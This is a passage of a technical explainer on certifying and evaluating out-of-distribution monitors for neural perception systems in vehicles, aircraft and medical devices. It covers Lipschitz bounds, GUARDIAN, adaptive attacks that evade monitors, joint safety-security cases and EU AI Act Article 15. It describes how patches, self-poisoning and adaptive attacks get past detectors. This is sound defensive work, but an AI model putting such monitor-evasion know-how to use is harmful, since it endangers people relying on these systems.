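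$$s(x+\delta)\ \ge\ s(x)-L\|\delta\|\ =\ t+m-L\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side is above $t$ whenever

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{m}{L}.$$

No change smaller than this radius can suppress the alarm, regardless of how the attacker found the change. By the same argument, a change smaller than $m/L$ can't force an alarm on an acceptable image that scores $m$ below the threshold.

With $m=2$ and $L=50$, the radius is 0.04. In a 512 by 512 colour image, an attacker could stay within this radius by changing 104 of the 786,432 values by one step out of 255. A change of four steps to every value, which is hard to notice, has a Euclidean size of about 13.9, nearly 350 times the radius.

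A patch can be further outside the certified radius. If it covers 1% of the image, it contains about 7,864 values, and each can change by up to 1. The Euclidean size of the change can therefore reach $\sqrt{7864}$, or about 89, which is more than 2,000 times the radius. The certificate covers only changes whose total size is within the radius, while a patch attack limits the area and lets the pixels inside take any value, so the certificate doesn't show whether such a patch would defeat the monitor. For the certificate to cover this patch with the same $L$, the score would have to exceed the threshold by more than 4,400.

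Finding a useful $L$ is also difficult. A simple method multiplies together the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. Ten layers with a maximum factor of 3 each give $L=3^{10}=59{,}049$ and a radius of about 0.00003. The true $L$ may be far smaller, but the designer can only use a proven value.

Median smoothing can provide a different kind of certificate, although ROSS doesn't include one. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a change of Euclidean size $e$ can't push the median below the score at percentile $\Phi(-e/\sigma)$ of the original noisy scores, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma=0.1$ and $e=0.1$, that is the 16th percentile. But changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a change of Euclidean size 1.74, or 17 standard deviations, which is too large for the bound to give a useful guarantee.

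### Certified detection of altered images

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a detector of adversarial images. The detector uses the classifier's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores. If an attacker can change an ordinary image by at most $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean distance, and the margin changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, an altered image that gets a new label can have a margin of at most $K\varepsilon$. A detector that rejects every image with a margin of $K\varepsilon$ or less will therefore catch every successful attack within the limit, including adaptive attacks.

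The drawback is false alarms on ordinary images with small margins. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with $\varepsilon=0.5$, one version of the detector rejected 93.6% of ordinary images. Training the network on attacked images cut this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. A change of size $\varepsilon=0.5$, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each pixel value by only about 2.3 steps out of 255.

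On a larger ImageNet network with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the detector caught every attack in the test with a 3.6% false alarm rate. This limit allows only very small changes, since a change spread evenly across a standard 224 by 224 colour image would move each colour value by less than a tenth of an intensity step.

The full guarantee requires a $K$ proven for all inputs, which in practice requires a specially designed network. For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate $K$ near each image. On one CIFAR-10 network, their detectors caught every attack in the test, but only 62% to 82% of the attacks met the condition for a formal guarantee. On ImageNet, the detectors ran 9 to 20 times faster than randomised smoothing.

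With a proven $K$, a safety argument could include the claim that the detector rejects every image that is within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a correctly classified one but gets a different label. This claim covers attacks that start from familiar images (cells A and B), but not unknown objects that the classifier labels with a large margin, even in unaltered images.

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) presents SPADE, a test that measures the distance between an input's internal features and those of the nearest training example. SPADE is guaranteed to detect adversarial images only if the change to the image exceeds a minimum size, so a designer who relies on it needs another argument to cover smaller changes.

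### Activation monitors that resist forced alarms

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) uses provable bounds to widen the ranges of a range monitor. For each training image, the method calculates bounds on the values each neuron's activation could take if each input value changed by up to $\Delta$, and records those bounds instead of the single activation.

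Suppose a neuron computes $2a-3b$, and a training image gives $a=1$ and $b=0.5$. The plain monitor records 0.5. If both inputs can change by 0.1, the result can be as low as $2(0.9)-3(0.6)=0$ or as high as $2(1.1)-3(0.4)=1$, so the robust monitor records the range from 0 to 1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives valid bounds for a deep network, although they may be wider than necessary.

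The monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm on any input whose values are each within $\Delta$ of those of a training image, even if an attacker has altered the input to force one. A new photograph of the same road is usually not covered, because it differs from every training image by much more than $\Delta$, and a small change to it may still force an alarm. The designer can also apply $\Delta$ to the activations of an earlier layer, but the guarantee then covers changes in those activations, not in the pixels.

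The method gives no protection against evasion. Each robust range contains the plain one, so any input that evades the plain monitor also evades the robust one, and some inputs that the plain monitor flags will no longer raise an alarm.

Cheng tested the monitor on a laboratory race track with a network that planned a vehicle's path from camera images. The false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. At 10 images a second, that would be 45 false alarms an hour instead of 223. The monitor detected "roughly the same" share of unsuitable conditions, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track. The test included no attacks. Most of the extra computation happens before deployment, since the monitor still only compares activations with stored ranges while the vehicle is moving.

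The guarantee would let a developer state that no input within $\Delta$ of a recorded training image will trigger the monitor. It doesn't rule out evasion, though a reader could easily take "provably robust" to mean that it does.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that a detector can keep its guarantee on false alarms while missing most unfamiliar inputs. Its detector, WARDEN, learns from clearly unfamiliar inputs and has a certified limit on false alarms. The attack moves each unfamiliar input's features part of the way towards those of a familiar one. Moving them a quarter of the way cut the share detected from 61.5% to 21.6%, and moving them three quarters of the way cut it to 0.4%. The certified limit held throughout, and the average false alarm rate fell slightly, from 5.8% to 4.5%.

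### Bounding what an attack could hide

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) works out which positions an aircraft could be in if an attacker has altered the camera image. It then changes the steering command if any of those positions could become dangerous, without trying to detect the attack.

At each time step, GUARDIAN starts with the received image and an assumed limit on how far an attacker could have changed each value. Neural network verification software calculates the lowest and highest position estimates that any image within that limit could produce. GUARDIAN then widens this range by the network's largest expected error on an unaltered image.

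Suppose the network estimates that an aircraft is 7 metres right of the centreline, and the attack could have shifted the estimate by 2 metres in either direction. If the network's own error is at most 0.5 metres, the true position is between 4.5 and 9.5 metres right of the centreline. The runway edge is at 10 metres, so the controller has to steer as if the aircraft might be at 9.5 metres.

The second part uses a function $V$, calculated in advance, which is zero or higher for states from which the aircraft can stay on the runway despite wind and other disturbances. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible states, $u$ a steering command, $d$ a disturbance and $f(s,u,d)$ the next state. The filter calculates the worst case:

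$$\Phi(\mathcal{X},u)=\min_{s\in\mathcal{X},\,d} V\big(f(s,u,d)\big).$$

If $\Phi$ is at least zero, the filter passes the normal command through. Otherwise, it substitutes the command that maximizes $\Phi$.

Rober and colleagues tested this on an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. The network received images of only 8 by 16 pixels, and a PGD attack could change each value by up to 0.021, or about five steps out of 255. The attacked aircraft left the runway without the filter, but an aircraft that started from the same point with the filter stayed on. For about three metres, the calculated range of possible positions extended past the runway's edge, and the filter steered the aircraft as sharply right as possible. The researchers also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the calculated ranges, and all stayed on the runway.

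The attack targeted the network and not the filter, so this was not an adaptive test. However, the proof covers any attack that changes no value in the camera image by more than 0.021, including one chosen with full knowledge of the filter. The resulting claim would be that the aircraft stays on the runway under any such attack, provided the other assumptions hold.

GUARDIAN also assumes that the network's error on unaltered images stays within its bound. That may not hold on an unfamiliar runway or in snow, so GUARDIAN doesn't remove the need to detect unfamiliar conditions. It needs an accurate model of how the aircraft moves, and one steering direction that is safe from every dangerous position in the range. If the aircraft could be near either edge, turning right might save it or send it off the runway. A patch on the image or a false centreline on the ground can also easily exceed the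 limit of 0.021.

The filter can't detect an attack, so it uses the wider range of positions on ordinary images too, and may interrupt a safe command near the runway's edge. Each step took 0.032 seconds on a desktop processor, well within the controller's 0.1-second interval. Larger systems would be much harder to protect this way, because a 512 by 512 colour image has 6,144 times as many values as an 8 by 16 greyscale one, and the computation needed to find $V$ grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the vehicle's state.

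### Adding a second sensor, map or physical check

A second check helps against an attacker only if the same attack doesn't defeat both checks. Cheng and colleagues list several that don't rely on the network's internal workings: comparison with another sensor, physical knowledge such as Newton's laws, and consistency over time. One monitor they describe records the positions and sizes of objects in the training images, then raises an alarm when a detection doesn't fit. It would flag a pedestrian in the sky but miss a phantom pedestrian at the kerb. Comparing frames can expose a car that suddenly vanishes, but not one that an attack has hidden from the start.

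A map is useful because a sticker on a sign can't change it. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop even when the camera network misreads the sign. The map doesn't help with signs it doesn't include, such as a temporary sign at roadworks.

The rule for combining monitors also affects both the false alarm rate and how many monitors an attacker has to fool. Suppose two independent monitors each have a 5% false alarm rate. If either can trigger the fallback, the combined rate is 9.75%, and an attacker has to evade both monitors to suppress an alarm but can force one by fooling just one monitor. If both have to agree, the rate is 0.25%, but evading one monitor is enough to suppress the alarm. With three independent monitors and a majority vote, the rate is about 0.7%, and an attacker has to fool two of them to either suppress or force an alarm. Three cameras facing the same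 adversarial patch would still give little protection, because the patch could fool all of them at once.

Experimental results are mixed. The laser-based monitor of Terrosi and colleagues prevented more than half of the crashes, but it was tested without attacks. The objects in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* usually evaded both the camera and the LiDAR at once.

A second GUARDIAN experiment gives more limited support for diversity. A simulated vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks, and the attacker could alter all four measurements slightly. The attack caused larger errors when most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal than when they formed a square. Both layouts provided four measurements, but the distances to landmarks on the diagonal gave largely the same information.

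For the taxiing aircraft with separate position sensors, a developer could claim that an attacker who can change only the camera image cannot stop the position sensors from detecting that the aircraft has left the centreline. The developer wouldn't need to estimate how often the camera monitor misses an attack, provided that the position sensors work and don't use the camera.

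## Restating the safety claim when attackers are possible

A safety target such as "less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours" assumes that failures have a rate. Fog and worn lenses do, because they occur whether or not they will cause a crash. Attackers can choose to act when a crash is likely, so the rate $r$ in the hazard-rate formula has no reliable value for attacks.

Attackers can test methods in advance and choose one that works. Suppose each sticker design has a 2% chance of getting past a car's network and monitor, and an attacker with a copy of the software tries 100 designs. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. The attacker can then use a working design on the road repeatedly.

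Attackers also choose when and where to attack. Guidance from the University of York on an autonomous vehicle gives the example of an attacker who feeds the vehicle false data and applies its emergency brake at "opportune moments", such as in the middle of a junction.

Identical cars also share weaknesses. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 400 hours a year, and once in ten years an attack makes 1,000 of them fail on the same day. The average is 1,000 failures in 400 million hours, or $2.5\times10^{-6}$ per hour. A natural fault with the same average would cause about two failures a week, so engineers would soon notice it, but the attack could come after nearly ten years without a failure.

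Some crimes, such as car theft, are common enough for insurers to estimate how often they occur. If attacks on cameras ever became that common, a similar estimate might help with budgeting, but it would change whenever attackers found a better method.

### What a feasibility rating measures

Security engineers following ISO/SAE 21434 rate an attack's feasibility instead of its frequency, using four grades from very low to high. They combine this grade with the severity of the harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

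These feasibility ratings can go from low to high quickly, even if nothing about the car changes. An expert may need several weeks to design a sticker that evades a monitor, but once someone publishes a printable file, anyone with a printer can use it.

A feasibility rating is hard to combine with a numerical target because there is no data to determine what attack rate the rating corresponds to. Suppose a hazard has a limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour and natural causes use up half of it, leaving $5\times10^{-8}$ for attacks. The car passes if the team decides that "low feasibility" means $10^{-8}$ per hour, but if the team chooses $10^{-6}$, the attack rate is 20 times the remaining allowance.

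A code of practice from the IET, a British engineering institution, adds cyber security causes to fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of causes. The added branches can show where an attack would enter, but not how probable it is.

A better option is to define an attacker, assume that this attacker will strike, and argue that the system stays safe. The numerical target then covers only natural causes, and the argument about the defined attacker doesn't need an attack frequency. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) distinguishes resilience to "design basis" threats, which the designer has planned for, from resilience to threats beyond them. Attackers with greater abilities than the defined one remain a risk, and someone has to decide openly whether to accept it.

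### One safety case or two

Engineers usually write a safety case that assumes protected inputs and a separate security case that justifies this assumption. IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report on safety and security in industrial systems, supports this division by advising engineers to assume that the security measures are effective when they evaluate safety functions.

There are good practical reasons to keep safety and security analysis separate. Each team works on what it knows, and a newly discovered software flaw doesn't force an aircraft maker to redo its whole safety analysis. Separation also helps with secrecy, because suppliers, assessors and regulators may read a safety case, and a detailed account of how to evade a monitor would be useful to an attacker. Bloomfield and colleagues, who favour a joint approach, accept that product and project details can help someone attack a system.

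In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) outline how to assure the safety of systems such as automated emergency braking. They leave out security to keep their subject manageable, though they expect their approach to overlap usefully with it. One uncertainty they consider is a manhole cover that causes a false radar reflection. If someone left a metal plate on the road to produce the same reflection, that would be a matter for the security team, like the altered stop sign.

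Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a safety case should explicitly state its assumptions about attackers and their resources. The hazards stay the same, but engineers may have to revise their judgement of how likely each one is to cause an accident. In *Security-informed safety* (2023), the UK's National Protective Security Authority similarly describes a safety case that ignores security as "incomplete and unconvincing".

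Bloomfield and colleagues were writing about networked equipment when they warned that the "air gap" supposedly separating a safety system from the outside world is often a myth. The argument is stronger for cameras, because a company can try to isolate a computer network, but a camera on a public road records whatever is in front of it.

The safety case includes the claim that the OOD monitor will catch strange inputs. An attacker who evades the monitor defeats that claim, possibly in every car of the same model. Other ways to sabotage a road are also easy, such as stealing a stop sign or dropping a brick from a bridge, but nobody expects the safety case for a car's brakes to cover them. Those acts endanger human drivers too, and the safety case includes no claim that any component will prevent them.

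Assuming that inputs are protected is therefore reasonable where someone can enforce and check that protection, as with signed scans sent from a hospital scanner to a network, but not for a camera that views a public scene. A company can still keep two documents, as long as the safety case covers what happens when an attacker alters the scene.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest sorting issues by whether they concern only security, only safety, or both. For a car, theft of customer records would concern only security, fog would concern only safety, and a sticker that evades the monitor would concern both.

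Joint safety and security cases have drawbacks. UK safety engineers normally have to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be "problematical" for security risks. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, also reports that there is little guidance on how to structure a joint argument. Its *Security Informed Safety* (2025) offers a framework.

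### Rewriting the 95% claim

An invented example shows how much a safety claim changes once attackers are possible. A driverless shuttle carries staff around a private business park at up to 20 km/h. A camera network identifies objects so that the shuttle can steer around them, and an OOD monitor gently stops the shuttle if something looks unfamiliar. A separate laser scanner, running simple software without machine learning, triggers hard braking for anything solid in the shuttle's path.

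The original claim is: "The monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar inputs."

The team staged 1,000 separate scenes in the park, each with one object of a kind missing from the training data, and counted misses by scene rather than by video frame. At the released software's threshold, the monitor missed 50 objects. If the scenes are independent and typical of the site, the miss rate is at most about 6.3%, with 95% confidence. The claim becomes: "In daylight and rain at this site, the monitor misses at most 6.3% of unaltered, unfamiliar objects of the kinds tested."

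The team assumes an attacker who knows the network, the monitor and the threshold, and can practise on a copy for as long as necessary. The attacker can put up to one square metre of printed material on or beside an object but can't reach the shuttle's electronics, an assumption the security case has to support.

In the adaptive tests, the team attacked 100 of the objects, targeting the network and the monitor together. It counted an attack as successful only if the network classified the object as harmless and the monitor stayed silent long enough that the shuttle wouldn't have stopped. The attacks succeeded on 62 objects.

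The test shows that attackers can succeed on at least 62 of these 100 objects, and a better attack might succeed on all of them, so it would be wrong to conclude that the monitor detects 38% of attacks. Without a proof that limits such attacks, the safety case should assume that the monitor misses every attack.

**The fallback.** The claim against attackers now has to rest on the laser scanner. At 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², the stopping distance is

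$$5.56\times0.5+\frac{5.56^2}{2\times3}\approx 7.9\ \text{metres}.$$

In tests, the scanner detected solid objects at least 30 cm tall from 15 metres away, including ones covered in dark or shiny printed material. The shuttle can therefore stop in time even if the attack completely fools the camera. A forced alarm causes only a gentle stop on a private road, where the shuttles keep at least 20 metres apart.

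The operator withdraws the safety claim if anyone changes the network, monitor, threshold, scanner or speed limit without repeating the relevant tests. The operator also withdraws it if the scanner misses an object it should have detected, the shuttle moves to a public road, or someone demonstrates an attack that breaks one of the assumptions.

The rewritten claim is:

> At up to 20 km/h in the business park, the shuttle stops before hitting any stationary solid object that is at least 30 cm tall and at least 15 metres away when it enters the shuttle's path. This holds even if an attacker with full knowledge of the camera system adds up to one square metre of printed material and the monitor raises no alarm. With 95% confidence, the monitor misses at most 6.3% of unaltered, unfamiliar objects of the kinds tested. The operator withdraws these claims if any of the listed conditions occurs.

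| Part of the argument | Basis | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses at most 6.3% of unaltered objects | Measured | The test scenes are independent and typical of the site |
| Attacks evade the monitor for at least 62 of 100 objects | Measured | Nothing further, because the safety case assumes that all attacks succeed |
| The scanner detects objects from 15 metres | Measured | Attackers can't find printed material that hides an object from it |
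| The shuttle stops within 7.9 metres | Proved by calculation | The reaction time and braking are at least as good as stated |
| Attackers can't reach the electronics | Assumed | The evidence in the security case |

The new claim does not cover people who step out close to the shuttle, holes in the road or objects under 30 cm tall. The monitor may still help with these, but the claim does not rely on it to do so under attack. The example also depends on low speed and a private road. On a motorway, the scanner would have to detect objects much further away, and a needless stop could itself cause a crash.

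### What an attack evaluation has to report

An assessor needs enough detail about an adaptive attack to judge whether the attackers made a serious attempt, because running one does not by itself make an evaluation credible. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

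A report on a monitor should include:

- The exact versions of the network and monitor, and one fixed threshold with its false alarm rate on unaltered inputs.
- What the attackers knew, what they could change, and how much time, computing power and how many queries they had.
- Results for familiar and unfamiliar starting inputs, and for both evasion and forced alarms.
- How often the network was wrong while the monitor stayed silent, instead of a separate failure rate for each.
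- Every attack tried, including failed ones, with the weights and other settings used.
- What the vehicle, aircraft or clinician did next.

The report should also count an input as lost if *any* of the attacks succeeded on it, because the average success rate can understate the risk. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 30% of inputs. An attacker who can use all three succeeds on 30% of inputs if the attacks all work on the same ones, but on 90% if they work on entirely different ones.

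Some simple checks can reveal a weak attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend checking that attacks succeed more often as the allowed change to the input grows, and always succeed when there is no limit. They also treat it as a warning sign if a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one.

Teams also have to decide which attacks to test. Ferreira and colleagues recommend that a monitor's tests reflect any threat that the safety analysis finds likely for the application. Likelihood is a poor criterion for attacks because nobody can estimate it well. It makes more sense to include an attack if the defined attacker could carry it out and it could cause serious harm.

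### When to reopen the argument

A safety case for natural shifts can allow for some misses. The shuttle's monitor misses about one unfamiliar object in 20, so a single miss in service is expected. But if someone found a printed material that hid objects from the scanner, a single confirmed case would disprove the claim about attackers. Every shuttle would have the same weakness, so the operator should restrict the whole fleet at once instead of waiting to see how often the material is used.

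Successful evasion produces no alarm, so an operator that saves only the images that trigger the monitor will discard the evidence it needs most. It should also save the images whenever the laser scanner triggers braking for an object that the camera system had treated as harmless. Most of these cases will probably be ordinary errors, but if the same printed pattern keeps appearing in the images, someone may be attacking the shuttles.

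The safety argument may also need reopening before any incident on the road, because a researcher might publish a better attack or someone might leak the monitor's weights. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security controls weaken as attackers and technology improve, which may shorten the useful life of installed equipment. This matters particularly for aircraft, which can stay in service for decades. A claim that no known attack succeeds may no longer be true a year after a regulator approves the aircraft.

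They also make it a separate part of the argument to show that the device delivered to the customer is equivalent to the one the assessors evaluated, and note that this can be hard after "small" changes to a digital system. Retraining the perception network is one such change, and the team should repeat both the attack tests and the accuracy tests afterward.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

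The EU AI Act addresses natural shifts and attacks in separate paragraphs of Article 15. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that paragraph 4 covers unintentional causes of failure and paragraph 5 covers deliberate ones. The full text is in the European Commission's *Article 15*.

Under paragraph 4, high-risk AI systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Under paragraph 5, systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their vulnerabilities. Providers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail.

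An OOD monitor could be one of these measures, but Article 15 doesn't specifically require a test that attacks the network and monitor together, or set a maximum miss rate. However, Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act generally regulates whole AI systems, while most research tests individual models. A test that attacks the network but leaves out the monitor and fallback is therefore weak evidence that the system complies.

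The words "unauthorised third parties" may also leave a gap. A clinic that alters its own scans to get an insurance payment is an authorised user of the system, so it is unclear whether paragraph 5 covers this attack.

Article 15 reaches the three sectors in different ways:

| Sector | How Article 15 applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Directly, if the device counts as high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
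| Vehicles | Through vehicle rules, which must take it into account | 27 July 2026 for new rule-making |
| Aircraft | Through aviation rules, which must take it into account | 27 July 2026 for new rule-making |

For a medical device, high-risk status depends partly on whether the device needs a third-party conformity assessment. The AI must also be the device itself or a safety component of it. The July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, define safety components to include those whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, which describes a runtime monitor well.

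Device makers may not have to follow every part of Article 15. The amendments let the Commission limit specific duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, and require it to specify these limits by 2 August 2027. According to MedTech Europe, an industry association, medical technology remains subject to both the AI Act and the device regulations. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device regulations the primary framework.

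Article 15 affects car makers only indirectly, through the Commission, which must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain vehicle rules on AI safety components. The European Commission's *Article 109* sets out this duty for vehicle safety rules, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces the matching provision for vehicle approval. The same duty applies to aviation, and the 2026 amendments extended it to more parts of the EU's main aviation law. "Taken into account" leaves room for rules that fit each sector, so a future vehicle or aviation rule could require more or less detail on attacks than Article 15 does.

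The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason given was that the technical standards, which the Commission had requested by 30 April 2025, were late. Providers who follow an approved standard can presume that they comply with the requirements it covers, so how thoroughly they have to test for attacks may depend on those standards.

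A manufacturer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a device before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting Article 15's requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The discovery of a new attack wouldn't end this exemption, but redesigning the monitor to resist the attack might. The Medical Device Regulation's safety duties would apply either way.
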